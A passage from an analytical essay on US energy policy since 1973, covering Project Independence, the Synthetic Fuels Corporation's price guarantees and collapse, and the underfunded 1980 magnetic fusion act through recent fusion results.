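| The potential to be self-sufficient | Nixon, November 1973 | Enough domestic capacity to replace imports in an emergency |
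| Actual self-sufficiency | Nixon, at times, in January 1974 | Domestic production equal to consumption, whatever the cost |
| No Middle Eastern oil | Representative Romano Mazzoli and an internal Federal Energy Office report | Some conservation, and imports from other regions |
| Diverse suppliers | William Simon, head of the Federal Energy Office | Imports from so many countries that no group could cause a crisis |

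These goals called for different programs. A country that wanted only the potential to be self-sufficient could store oil or keep spare wells ready, though somebody would have to pay for capacity that usually sat idle. Actual self-sufficiency would have cost far more. In 1974 the National Academy of Engineering estimated that getting close to it would cost up to $600 billion, which The New Atlantis puts at about twice that year's federal budget.

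Avoiding Middle Eastern oil would have been cheaper but would have protected the country less than it seemed. Oil trades on a world market, so Canadian oil also becomes more expensive when Saudi Arabia cuts production. The world market had also weakened the embargo, because the producers could not stop all their oil from reaching American ports. Nixon expected a shortage of 10% to 17%, but the embargo reduced supply by only about 5%.

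Simon's version accepted imports and tried to make them safer. The research organization RAND similarly recommended that the government influence where imports came from and plan substitutes for any that stopped. The United States eventually came closest to this version, mostly through ordinary trade. By the 2000s it bought oil from more than sixty countries and imported over half of what it used, without the shortages of the 1970s.

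Federal price controls worked against all four goals, because they encouraged people to use oil and gave companies less reason to produce it. Nixon had imposed controls in 1971 to fight inflation, and the controls on oil lasted in some form for the rest of the decade. He exempted oil from new wells, but told Congress that he would not have consumers "paying a dollar a gallon" for gasoline. Grossman argues that the long lines at gas stations were caused by the controls and the government's attempt to allocate fuel among regions, not by the embargo. That goes too far, because the embargo did make oil scarcer and more expensive. But the controls probably explain why a fairly small loss of supply caused so much disruption.

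Officials soon had to quantify the conflict between cheap energy and domestic energy. In November 1974 the Federal Energy Administration published a multivolume Project Independence report. *Project Independence*, an article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed the report at the time. Nixon had resigned that August, and the agency replaced his 1980 deadline with a target of "security" by 1985.

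The agency calculated that if oil cost $11 a barrel, the country would import about 3 million barrels a day in 1985. At $7 a barrel it would import about 12 million, because people would use more and domestic companies would produce less. Expensive oil would bring the country closer to independence but reduce estimated economic growth from 3.7% a year to 3.2%. The agency concluded that Americans would be better off with $7 oil and less self-sufficiency.

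It also found that stockpiling oil would be a cheap way to protect against an import cutoff. A one-year cutoff would do about $200 billion of damage if oil had been at $7 a barrel and the country was importing heavily. A stockpile of a billion barrels would cut that to less than $40 billion, and storing it for ten years would cost about $6.3 billion. The agency expected synthetic fuels to contribute very little by 1985 at any oil price.

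These estimates were rough. In its *Review of the 1974 Project Independence Evaluation System* (1976), GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found serious problems in the Federal Energy Administration's methods for estimating oil and gas supply and the effects of prices. The agency's next forecast, *National energy outlook*, projected 1985 imports of 1 million to 13.5 million barrels a day, depending on policy. *Time* noted that none of the forecast's seven scenarios ended in total independence.

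By 1980 the country had neither reached self-sufficiency nor gained the capacity for it. According to federal statistics, net oil imports rose from about 6.0 million barrels a day in 1973 (35% of consumption) to 8.6 million in 1977, then fell to about 6.4 million in 1980 (37%). The 1980 share was lower than Nixon had forecast. He had warned that imports would reach roughly half of consumption by then if past trends continued. Much of the difference probably came from higher prices and from Alaskan oil, which began to flow in 1977 through a pipeline that Congress had approved in 1973.

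### Four agencies in four years

The government reorganized repeatedly while it looked for a goal. Nixon created the Federal Energy Office in December 1973 to allocate fuel, control prices and carry out Project Independence. By April 1974 it had nearly 2,500 employees. *The Federal Energy Administration* (Anders, 1980), an official history, records that the office's objectives changed "from month to month and even from week to week," and that Simon's deputy, John Sawhill, saw no point in a formal system for reporting on them.

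The Federal Energy Administration replaced the office in June 1974. Congress recognized that the energy problem was long-term but authorized the new agency for only two years. Sawhill, who now led it, came under attack for proposing a higher gasoline tax and resigned in October. The tax would have been one of the more direct ways to reduce imports, but few politicians would accept higher gasoline prices.

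Long-term research went to another agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration, which opened in January 1975. According to *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration* (Buck, 1982), it began with 7,222 employees and an estimated budget of $3.6 billion. Much of the agency came from the old Atomic Energy Commission, including its weapons laboratories and factories, a legacy of the Manhattan Project. Its first administrator, Robert Seamans, had been NASA's deputy administrator. He wanted to explore every promising source of energy and avoid a rigid plan, and the agency worked on coal, nuclear power, fusion, solar and geothermal energy, and conservation.

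President Jimmy Carter merged both agencies into the Department of Energy in 1977. The law that created the department combined more than thirty energy functions from across the government, according to the department's *Our History*. The department opened with duplicate staffs for policy, budgets and personnel, and officials had to merge them while running the programs.

The reorganizations caused delays, but a single agency would not have given anyone the control Groves had. An energy secretary could pay for research and regulate some prices, but private companies owned most of the wells, refineries and power plants, and millions of people decided what to drive and how to heat their homes.

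Lack of money is not a good explanation either. The Congressional Research Service calculated that federal energy technology research averaged $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980, in 2008 dollars. Apollo averaged the same, and the Manhattan Project averaged $4 billion. Energy research cost $118 billion in total from 1974 to 2008, more than either program. In its peak year, however, it took 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the peak-year share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

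President Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, asked for much more. In his *Letter to the Speaker of the House* (October 1975), he estimated that energy independence would require $600 billion of investment over ten years and said that private lenders would not finance some of the riskier projects. He proposed an Energy Independence Authority that could invest up to $100 billion over seven years and would close after ten. His energy chief, Frank Zarb, told reporters that $25 billion would be equity and $75 billion debt, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's record of the briefing.

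The plan gave taxpayers some protection. The authority could have supported only projects that would not go ahead without it, and it would have had to stop investing if an annual independent audit showed that its expected losses were too high. But it could have spent money on almost any energy project, and Grossman thought it would have attracted many companies looking for subsidies. Congress rejected the plan without a vote. In 1976 the House also defeated, by one vote, a smaller plan to guarantee $3.5 billion of loans for synthetic fuels. One Democrat called that plan a giveaway to the big energy companies.

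### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Synthetic fuels, or synfuels, are substitutes for ordinary oil and natural gas, made from coal, oil shale (a rock that yields oil when heated) and similar materials. The United States had enough coal to last for centuries, and chemists had known for decades how to turn it into gas or liquid fuel. The science was therefore much more settled than it had been for cancer, and the difficulty was making the fuel cheaply.

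The government had tried to develop synthetic fuels decades before Project Independence. Grossman (2009), in *U.S. Energy Policy and the Presumption of Market Failure*, writes that Congress provided $30 million in 1944 for research into synthetic fuels for wartime. By 1948 a government scientist was predicting that synthetic gasoline would soon compete with ordinary gasoline. The Bureau of Mines asked for $8.7 billion to produce a million barrels a day, but Congress did not provide it. Demonstration plants showed that fuel from coal cost far more than oil, and the government dropped the coal program in 1952.

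The idea returned after 1973. In 1975 Robert Fri, deputy head of the Energy Research and Development Administration, told Congress that synfuel production could reach 5 million barrels a day by 1995 and 10 million by 2000. Carter was more cautious at first, warning in 1977 that if Congress did not act on his energy bill, the country would end up with "ill-considered, last-minute crash programs."

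Two years later he proposed one, after the Iranian revolution had cut off most of that country's oil in early 1979, prices had begun climbing and gas lines had returned. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, the House responded to public pressure to "do something" by approving a fairly modest $3 billion program of price guarantees and promises to buy synfuels. The program had grown far larger by the time Congress passed the Energy Security Act in 1980. *Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz, 2012), a political science dissertation, classes both the resulting program and Ford's authority as examples of a "crash program" that followed an energy shock.

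The plan was to spend $88 billion through a new Synthetic Fuels Corporation, though Congress initially authorized only $20 billion of that. The plan set production targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992, counting synthetic gas at its equivalent in oil. Unlike Project Independence, the program had numerical targets that anyone could check. But they measured only how much fuel companies made, not whether it was worth the cost.

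A 1983 brief by the Congressional Research Service (1983) describes the corporation as an independent federal body that could support fuels from coal, oil shale, tar sands, peat and some heavy oils. It was closer to an investment bank than to the Manhattan District. With about 225 employees, it waited for companies to propose plants, negotiated financial help with them and left them to build and run whatever it approved. It could offer several kinds of help:

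- With a *loan guarantee*, the government promised to repay a company's lenders if the company could not.
- With a *price guarantee*, it promised to make up the difference if the market price of the fuel fell below an agreed level.
- With a *purchase agreement*, it promised to buy the fuel itself.

Congress knew that the corporation would take time to set up, so the act also started a temporary program under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support industries the military needs. According to *A Billion Here, A Billion There* (1980), a legal analysis of the act, this "fast start" program could use the same kinds of help to obtain synfuels for national defense. The government could have been a real buyer under this program, as it was with the bomb. But the armed forces used only a fraction of 2 million barrels a day, so producers would have had to sell the rest to other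 customers.

Supporters of the program expected synthetic fuels to sell because government analysts and some private ones forecast that oil would reach $120 a barrel, adjusted for inflation, by the mid-1990s. At that price, synfuels would have been very profitable. Companies were still reluctant to invest, and supporters took this as evidence that private markets were too shortsighted. Grossman argues that the companies were right to hesitate, because high prices were already encouraging them to look for more conventional oil and there was no good reason to think the world was running out.

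Grossman writes with hindsight, but five federal agencies, including Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, criticized the program at the time for relying on untried technology and setting unrealistic goals. Coal conversion was an old idea, but nobody had built the kind of American industry that the targets required.

### A guaranteed price in a falling market

A price guarantee moves the risk that worried synfuel investors from the company to the government. For example, the government might guarantee $50 a barrel to a plant that makes 10,000 barrels a day, or 3.65 million a year, and agree to pay no more than $500 million in total. These figures are illustrative, but real guarantees also had limits.

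| Market price of oil | Government pays per barrel | Government pays per year | Time until the $500 million runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Nothing | Nothing | Never |
| $35 | $15 | $55 million | About 9 years |
| $15 | $35 | $128 million | About 4 years |

When oil is at $60 a barrel, the company sells its fuel on the market and the guarantee costs taxpayers nothing. If oil falls to $15, the company still receives $50, but taxpayers provide $35 of it. After about four years the guarantee money runs out and the company receives only $15. If running the plant costs $25 a barrel, the company then loses $10 on every barrel and will probably close the plant, even though it works perfectly.

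The government therefore pays the most when the country least needs the fuel. That is manageable for a small program, but at the 1992 target of 2 million barrels a day, a gap of $35 a barrel would have cost about $25.6 billion a year. The bomb project had no equivalent risk because the bomb had no cheaper competitor.

Oil prices peaked at about $35 a barrel in 1981 and began to fall in the middle of 1982. Companies lowered their expectations and withdrew, and the corporation soon had few projects left to support, according to Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*. Four of the handful still in negotiation involved tar sands, according to Resources' *Synfuels*, although the United States had much less tar sand than coal or oil shale. The proposals left for the corporation to choose from were not necessarily the ones that would have mattered most in another oil crisis.

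The corporation made its first binding award in July 1983, offering up to $120 million in price guarantees to the Cool Water project in California. The plant turned coal into gas and used the gas to generate electricity. In early 1984 it was still the only project with a final commitment. Cool Water began operating that spring, and Resources treated it as a notable exception to the general collapse.

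The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which made gas from coal and had loans guaranteed by the Department of Energy, had a much harder time. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985) reported that the project had gone well and had met its production requirements for commercial operation, but that energy prices were too low to make it economical. On 16 July 1985 the corporation agreed in principle to provide up to $720 million in price guarantees over ten years if the department changed the terms of its loan guarantee.

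The department refused two weeks later, although another part of the government had offered to support the plant for longer. It said the deal would not keep the plant running in the long term at a reasonable cost to taxpayers. On 1 August the companies withdrew and defaulted on $1.54 billion of guaranteed debt, as GAO recorded. An electricity cooperative later bought the plant from the government and was able to keep it running, partly because it did not have to recover the plant's original cost.

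The corporation's managers made its problems worse. President Ronald Reagan fired the whole board soon after he took office in 1981. The new chairman, Edward Noble, came from the oil services business. The new president, Victor Schroeder, was an Atlanta real estate executive whose only apparent connection to energy was his friendship with Noble. In 1983 three directors publicly accused Schroeder of mismanagement and improprieties, and he resigned that August. The Justice Department investigated him but dropped the case for lack of evidence. Resources also blamed the new leaders for believing that "the market knows best" when their job was to support fuels that the market would not.

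In 1984 Congress took back $7.2 billion of the original $20 billion, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*. The next year it voted to close the corporation, which shut on 18 April 1986, years before its planned end in the 1990s. Oil prices were already falling before the vote, but the steepest drop came afterward, in early 1986, so falling prices explain only part of the decision. The Congressional Research Service also lists environmental problems, administrative difficulties and the Reagan administration's lack of support.

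The program was easy to cancel because Congress had created it in a crisis, and by the time the crisis ended, few members had constituents who depended on it. Canceling it probably saved money. Grossman estimates that the program wasted between $1 billion and $3 billion, a small part of the planned $88 billion. The corporation fell so far short of its production targets that it never had to pay for most of the planned production.

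### Grossman's "Apollo fallacy"

The case fits Grossman's (2009) argument in *The Apollo Fallacy and its Effect on U.S. Energy Policy* that politicians who model energy programs on Apollo confuse an engineering problem with a commercial one. NASA had to put people on the moon and bring them home, and the cost hardly mattered. If the goal had been affordable holidays on the moon, he writes, Apollo would count as a colossal waste of money.

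Companies could already make working versions of most of the energy technologies that presidents promoted, such as synthetic fuel, solar water heaters and electric cars. The government wanted these products to become cheap and reliable enough for ordinary customers to choose them over existing ones. A program cannot simply announce that it has reached this goal, because the price of the older product keeps changing and customers may want years of evidence before they trust the new one.

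Grossman's other main example is the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles, which President Bill Clinton began in 1993 with General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. Its goal was an affordable family car that could travel 80 miles on a gallon of gasoline, about four times the average of American cars at the time. The companies were to have production prototypes by 2004. The White House said the technical challenge was at least as great as Apollo's.

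The companies built prototypes with very high mileage, but as early as 1996, some scientists estimated that such a car might cost as much as $40,000 more than a conventional one. Gasoline was cheap, and Americans were buying larger vehicles. The government ended the partnership in 2001, after spending about $1.5 billion on it. The National Research Council, which reviewed the project, concluded that no reasonable amount of money would ensure success, because the project lacked breakthrough ideas and talented people more than it lacked funding.

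Toyota and Honda, which the partnership had excluded, aimed lower. Their hybrid cars, which combine a gasoline engine with an electric motor, got close to 50 and 60 miles per gallon. Both companies lost money on them at first, but by 2008, with gasoline above $4 a gallon, Toyota had sold its millionth Prius. Grossman considers this the clearest evidence that companies risking their own money do better than a government program.

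His own footnotes complicate the comparison. The American government had supported early research on hybrids in the 1970s, and the Japanese government had given its carmakers some money to help them meet California's pollution rules. Toyota and Honda deserve credit for choosing a product that people would buy, but they had benefited from public support and were responding partly to regulation.

Grossman also claimed that no government had ever forced a commercially viable alternative energy product into existence. That claim was easier to defend in 2009 than it is now, because solar panels and batteries have since become cheap enough to compete in many markets, after decades of public research, subsidies and purchase requirements in several countries. No single crash program with a deadline produced this result, so his criticism of the Apollo model mostly holds. But the result weakens his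 broader case that the government should do little beyond research, taxes on conventional fuels and better market rules.

Governments can also create customers by law. In 2007 Congress required fuel companies to use growing amounts of ethanol, and the rules still call for 15 billion gallons a year from corn. This guaranteed market expanded the corn ethanol industry, which already had a working technology and the support of powerful farmers who wanted to sell the crop. Congress also expected large amounts of ethanol from grasses and wood chips, but the mandate did not supply the missing technology, and little of that ethanol has appeared, even with a tax credit of $1 a gallon.

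A sympathetic reviewer of Grossman's 2013 book for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes government intervention in markets, thought the Apollo argument could go further. He wrote that NASA and the Manhattan Project also had goals that people knew were attainable, unlike a program to cure cancer. Whether a goal is attainable is a separate problem from whether anyone will buy the result. Research might have made the super-efficient car cheaper, but no discovery at the Great Plains plant could have stopped the price of oil from falling.

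### Insurance, refrigerators and shale

Defenders of synfuels called them a form of insurance, and paying for fire insurance isn't a waste just because the house never burns down. In 1980 the country had good reason to fear another oil crisis, and oil prices did reach new highs in the 2000s. On this view, the government should have kept a few plants going so that companies would know how to build more if they needed to. Before the corporation closed, Resources argued that synfuels could still play an important part in the long run.

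This is a reasonable case for a small program, but not for a plan to make 2 million barrels a day by 1992. That plan would have committed the country to one expensive kind of protection before anyone knew what the plants would cost. The Heritage Foundation made much the same distinction in 1985, when it proposed limiting the corporation's work to avoid "huge, premature investments" in commercial plants. Cool Water and Great Plains provided some of the knowledge that a smaller program would have aimed for.

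Stored oil was better insurance against a sudden cutoff. In 1975 Congress ordered the Federal Energy Administration to create a strategic petroleum reserve, scheduled to hold 150 million barrels by the end of 1978 and 500 million by the end of 1982. The government bought the oil itself, so the reserve needed no private customers and no new technology. The reserve could still lose money, and the Project Independence report had estimated that a fall in the price from $11 to $7 a barrel would cost $4 billion for every billion barrels stored. But the oil would still be available in an emergency, and presidents have sold some of it during several, including the 1991 Gulf War and the disruption after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

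Research on energy efficiency may have been the best investment. Robert Fri, who in 1975 had predicted 10 million barrels of synfuel a day, later wrote about a study of the results of federal energy research between 1980 and 2000. According to Grossman, the government spent more than $13 billion on the programs in the study, which produced about $40 billion in benefits. Three-quarters of the benefits came from 0.1% of the spending. The most valuable work was on better refrigerators, window insulation and components for fluorescent lights. More than $9 billion went to prominent alternative energy projects that produced no measurable economic benefit.

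The comparison is a little unfair to the larger projects, since nobody could have known in advance which 0.1% would pay off, and a figure for economic benefits leaves out any value they had as insurance. But the successful projects, unlike synfuels, didn't need a high oil price to be useful. A refrigerator that uses less electricity saves its owner money whether oil costs $15 or $35. The government could also require manufacturers to use the results, because the 1975 energy act authorized efficiency standards for household appliances.

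The shale boom did more than any of these programs to reduce net imports, but people still disagree about how much credit the government deserves for it. From the 2000s, companies extracted large amounts of gas and then oil from shale by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid. The oil shale of the synfuels program is a different rock that has to be heated to produce oil. In 2019 the United States exported more energy than it imported for the first time since 1952.

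Those who credit the government for shale gas point out that federal agencies began studying gas in eastern shale in 1976, paid for drilling experiments and shared the results with companies. Congress also created a tax credit for gas from unconventional sources in 1980. Skeptics give most of the credit to Mitchell Energy, a Texas company that spent years looking for a cheap way to fracture shale and took most of the commercial risk. The federal work probably made the early experiments easier, but Mitchell found a profitable method, and other companies copied it because gas prices were high.

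The federal shale program was small and long-term, and had no deadline for making the country energy independent. The shale boom also did not provide all the protection Nixon had promised. The United States still imports millions of barrels of crude oil a day because many of its refineries are designed for heavier oil than shale produces, and American drivers still pay more when the world price rises. In June 2022, when the country was a net exporter of energy, the average price of gasoline passed $5 a gallon for the first time.

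## Whether the money lasts: the 1980 fusion program

In October 1980 Carter signed a law that made it a national goal to run a demonstration fusion power plant around the year 2000. Congress declared that the effort would require doubling the fusion budget within seven years. Seven years later the budget was smaller than at the start, even before adjusting for inflation, and nobody has yet built such a plant.

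Fusion joins the nuclei of light atoms, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, and releases energy. Existing nuclear plants split heavy atoms instead. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only in a hot gas, or plasma, at about 100 million degrees Celsius. The plasma must also be dense enough and hold its heat long enough. An experiment reaches breakeven when the reactions release as much energy as it takes to heat the plasma. A power plant must also run reliably for years, make its own tritium (which is rare in nature), survive constant bombardment by neutrons and turn the heat into more electricity than it uses.

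Most of the American civilian program worked on magnetic fusion, in which magnetic fields hold the plasma away from the machine's walls. The leading design was the doughnut-shaped tokamak. The main alternative, the mirror, was a long tube with strong magnets at each end.

### What the law contained

The law's chief sponsor was Representative Mike McCormack, a Washington Democrat and former chemist at the Hanford plutonium works. In his signing statement, Carter credited McCormack and four senators and called the law a "reasonable approach" (Carter, 1980, *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*).

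The U.S. Congress' *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* does not mention $20 billion, though people often describe the fusion program as a 20-year, $20 billion effort. Several of the act's other provisions were also weaker than their reputation suggests.

| Usual description | What the statute provided |
|---|---|
| $20 billion over 20 years | No total; money for fiscal 1981 only, in whatever amount the annual authorization law set |
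| A doubled budget | A finding that faster progress would require a doubling within seven years, with increases of 25% in both fiscal 1982 and 1983 |
| A test reactor by 1990 | An instruction to begin designing one, so that it could operate no later than 1990 |
| A power plant by 2000 | A "national goal" of a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century," which did not have to compete on price |
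| A national fusion engineering center | A plan for a center, including advice on whether to create one at all |

In 1983 the Department of Energy told General Accounting Office auditors that the $20 billion figure was in the original House bill but not in the Senate bill or the final act. The department's letter appears in the office's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983). Congress did provide $20 billion for a new energy source in 1980, but the money went to the Synthetic Fuels Corporation.

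Congress justified the act with a finding that money, "rather than technical barriers," was limiting progress. But the magnetic fusion budget had already grown from $40 million in fiscal 1973 to $316 million in fiscal 1977, according to the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's table *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*. Adjusted for inflation, the budget peaked in fiscal 1977, three years before the act.

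### Dates with prices attached

The belief that money would determine the date came largely from the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan described five levels of effort, called "Logics," and estimated when each would produce a demonstration reactor. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and run from fiscal 1978 until the reactor starts. The averages are calculated from the totals.

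| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | Possibly never | No estimate | No estimate |
| II. Moderate expansion | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.58 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $0.74 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $0.92 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.55 billion |

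On these estimates, finishing in 1993 would cost slightly less than finishing in 2005, because the government would run its laboratories for fewer years. Only the fastest schedule would cost much more. This was a strong argument for spending quickly, provided the experiments went well. Because they might not, the planners scheduled reviews, beginning with tokamaks in 1979, and a poor result could have made them reconsider. They also said they could not work out whether a faster program would be riskier overall.

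The Ford administration chose a slower pace, aiming for a reactor between 2005 and 2010. The congressional committee in charge of atomic energy called the delay "unacceptable" and added money, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), a history written for the Congressional Research Service. In 1979 the Department of Energy gave the House a new estimate of $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars for a demonstration plant by 2000, with spending of up to $700 million a year. A plant by 1995 would cost $12.1 billion.

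### What Congress provided

The next table shows the magnetic fusion budget, in millions of dollars, for the twenty years the act was supposed to cover. The first column of figures is from the Princeton laboratory, and the other two convert them to 1981 dollars with the laboratory's price index.

| Fiscal year | Budget | In 1981 dollars | Running total in 1981 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 394 | 394 | 394 |
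| 1982 | 451 | 424 | 818 |
| 1983 | 461 | 416 | 1,234 |
| 1984 | 469 | 407 | 1,641 |
| 1985 | 430 | 361 | 2,002 |
| 1986 | 362 | 296 | 2,297 |
| 1987 | 342 | 271 | 2,568 |
| 1988 | 331 | 254 | 2,822 |
| 1989 | 345 | 253 | 3,075 |
| 1990 | 317 | 223 | 3,298 |
| 1991 | 284 | 192 | 3,490 |
| 1992 | 332 | 219 | 3,709 |
| 1993 | 327 | 210 | 3,919 |
| 1994 | 322 | 202 | 4,121 |
| 1995 | 350 | 215 | 4,336 |
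| 1996 | 239 | 144 | 4,480 |
| 1997 | 230 | 136 | 4,616 |
| 1998 | 232 | 136 | 4,752 |
| 1999 | 230 | 133 | 4,885 |
| 2000 | 250 | 144 | 5,028 |

By 2000 the program had received about $5.0 billion in 1981 dollars, or 42% of the department's 1979 estimate. Without adjusting for inflation, the total was $6.7 billion, a third of the famous $20 billion. Funding fell even further short of the 1976 plan, with fusion receiving about 30% of the cost of the "aggressive" schedule from fiscal 1978 to 1998. Its average annual budget was less than 40% of what the planners wanted for even the slowest schedule with a target date.

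The General Accounting Office calculated that the increases in the act would have brought the budget to $616 million in fiscal 1983 and $788 million in fiscal 1988. In early 1983 the program was running at $466 million a year, already 24% below the $616 million, and by 1988 it had well under half of the $788 million.

### Why the law did not hold

One Congress cannot make the next one appropriate money, and the 1980 act did little to constrain later Congresses. The doubling was only a finding, with no legal force. The act also let the Department of Energy sign contracts only up to the amount Congress had already appropriated. This is a normal safeguard, but it kept officials from committing the government to a reactor that would have been expensive to cancel. The U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and declaration of policy* (2024) still sets out the act's goals, which require no money to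 keep.

The program also lost political sponsors within a month of the signing, when voters voted out Carter, McCormack and Frank Church, one of the four senators Carter had credited. The Reagan administration then asked the department to redo its budget requests. The fiscal 1982 request fell from $506 million to $460 million, and Congress appropriated $451 million.

This was mild by the standards of the time. Reagan's first budget cut the request for renewable energy research from $654 million to $242 million, while fusion got an increase. Rowberg explains that the new administration wanted to stop paying for work it thought companies should do but keep supporting basic research. Fusion was so far from the market that it counted as basic research. The steep cuts to fusion came later, when the administration's request fell from $483 million for fiscal 1985 to $333 million for fiscal 1987.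 In three of the four years from 1985 to 1988, Congress provided even less than requested.

By then oil prices had fallen and Congress was worried about the deficit. Fusion had never been a quick substitute for oil, as its supporters in Congress knew, so cheaper oil did not change the scientific case for it. But the program needed twenty years of rising budgets, and the anxiety about energy that led to the funding boom of the 1970s lasted less than ten. Fusion funding shrank along with the rest of energy research. The Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018) shows the department's energy research budget falling from about $8.6 billion in fiscal 1979 to about $2.0 billion a year in the late 1990s, in 2016 dollars.

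By 1983 the department had given up on the act's main projects, the 1990 test reactor and the demonstration plant. It intended instead to build a single machine somewhere between the two and leave the rest to industry. Industry representatives told the auditors that companies would not commit large sums until a prototype had shown that fusion could be commercial. The energy secretary also postponed the engineering center as premature. An overall management plan due in January 1982 had still not reached Congress in March 1983.

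Some of the cuts removed work that a later program would need. The department halted construction of a facility in Richland, Washington, that would have tested reactor materials under intense neutron bombardment. The department's director of energy research said the facility could produce the necessary data in three to five years, while the smaller remaining machine would need 500 to 2,000 years. At the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, the department finished a large mirror machine in 1986 and mothballed it before running any experiments. That left the tokamak as the only major contender, although the act had called for research on several designs to find the best one.

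Two proposed successors to the Princeton tokamak were also dropped in the 1990s. By 1993 the official date for a demonstration plant had moved to 2025, according to AIP's *Department of Energy FY94 Budget* (1993). In 1995 Congress provided 40% less than the department had requested for the following year and told it to concentrate on science. In 1998 Congress ended American participation in ITER, an international project to build a much larger tokamak.

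### Never tried, or not ready?

Fusion does not fit well with Grossman's account of energy programs built on the Apollo model, a group in which he also includes synthetic fuels and the super-efficient car. He writes that Congress authorized large sums for each program, and that the government scaled them back as costs rose and results disappointed. But the 1980 fusion act authorized no large sum, and the first cuts came in 1981, before the program's most important machine, the $314 million Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, had produced any results. The reactor made its first plasma in December 1982.

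Supporters of fusion can therefore say that nobody tried the crash program. Rowberg thought that with enough money, scientists might have proved fusion feasible, and possibly run a demonstration plant, on the schedule of the 1970s plans. The experiments that did go ahead give this some support. In 1994 the Princeton machine produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, a little over a quarter of the power used to heat the plasma. In 1997 JET, a larger European tokamak, produced about two-thirds of its heating power. Neither broke even, but the results suggested that a bigger tokamak would. The Princeton team had planned to reach breakeven in 1986, but did not begin experiments with the full deuterium-tritium fuel until late 1993.

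But the physics was less settled than Congress believed. In 1976 the electrons in tokamak plasmas were at a tenth to a fifth of the temperature a reactor needs. The planners warned that heat might escape differently as plasmas got hotter, and were relying on the next machines to find out. In the early 1980s researchers found that tokamaks held their heat less well as heating power increased, which undermined any reactor design based on the earlier results. In 1982 a German team discovered that under some conditions the edge of the plasma suddenly became a better insulator, and the plasma held its heat about twice as long. No theory had predicted this "high-confinement mode." Researchers later traced much of the heat loss to small-scale turbulence they could not calculate reliably at the time.

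This discovery is evidence for both sides. It came from a medium-sized experiment only two years after the act, so a better-funded program with more machines might have made similar discoveries sooner. But under the 1976 plan's "aggressive" schedule, engineers would have started building the next large tokamak in 1979, three years too early to design it around the new mode, which ITER's designers now depend on. The Princeton machine, designed in the 1970s, was poorly suited to that mode.

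A crash program could have paid for such mistakes. Groves stripped out a nearly finished factory when a better design appeared, and the fusion planners had allowed for three large test machines, not one. But Groves's scientists were already confident that the bomb would explode, while fusion researchers still had to learn how a reactor-sized plasma would behave.

In 1985, the U.S. Department of Energy judged that "it is not possible to design a fusion reactor" yet. In the preface to the department's *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985), its research director, Alvin Trivelpiece, wrote that some problems had proved harder than expected, that finishing by 2000 was less urgent, and that researchers generally agreed they could solve the remaining problems. Officials whose budget was falling had reason to stress the difficulties, but experimental results from the previous few years support their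 account.

The crash program was never tried, and it would probably have missed its deadline if it had been. More money would very likely have brought a larger tokamak and better data on materials well before 2000. But a working power plant by 2000 would have required correctly designing a machine that nobody understood yet, and then building a second machine that produced electricity reliably.

ITER's history also suggests that the 1980 schedule was too optimistic. The project, which the United States rejoined under an agreement that took effect in 2007, has roughly the same purpose as the test reactor the act planned for 1990. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), the partners first expected to finish construction in 2016 for $10 billion. In July 2024 they moved full operation to 2039, and the cost estimate is now about twice the original.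 ITER is probably slower than a national project would be, because seven partners share the work and supply many of the parts. Still, after decades of government support, it has not yet produced a plasma.

### Fusion since 2022

The first experiment to release more fusion energy than it took to drive the reaction came from a different program, inertial fusion, in which lasers or other pulses of energy crush a tiny fuel capsule so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart. The Department of Energy funds this research mainly to maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Unlike magnetic fusion, it therefore had a government customer that needed the results whatever the price of oil. PPPL's table shows inertial fusion's budget overtaking magnetic fusion's in fiscal 1996 and growing to more than double it by fiscal 1999, partly to build the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore.

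In December 2022 the facility's lasers delivered about 2 megajoules of energy to a capsule, which released about 3. This was a scientific landmark but a long way from a power plant, since the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid and the burn lasted less than a nanosecond. A plant would need far more efficient lasers and might have to ignite a fresh capsule ten times a second. Livermore has repeated the result several times, but as of October 2025 no other laboratory had reported achieving it.

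Private investors now spend more on fusion than the federal civilian program does. The Congressional Research Service cites an industry survey in which 53 companies reported raising $2.2 billion in 2025, nearly three times the government's fusion science budget. They reported raising almost $9 billion since 2021. Most of the companies expect a commercially viable plant by 2035. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak, aims for net energy in 2027 and has agreed to sell Google power from a planned 400-megawatt plant in Virginia. Helion Energy has promised Microsoft electricity in 2028. These contracts give the companies likely customers, which the 1980 program did not have, but the customers pay only if the plants work. The companies also have good reason to give investors early dates, and confident forecasts have been wrong before, as when the physicist Richard Post predicted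 in 1971 that fusion would be economical by 1990.

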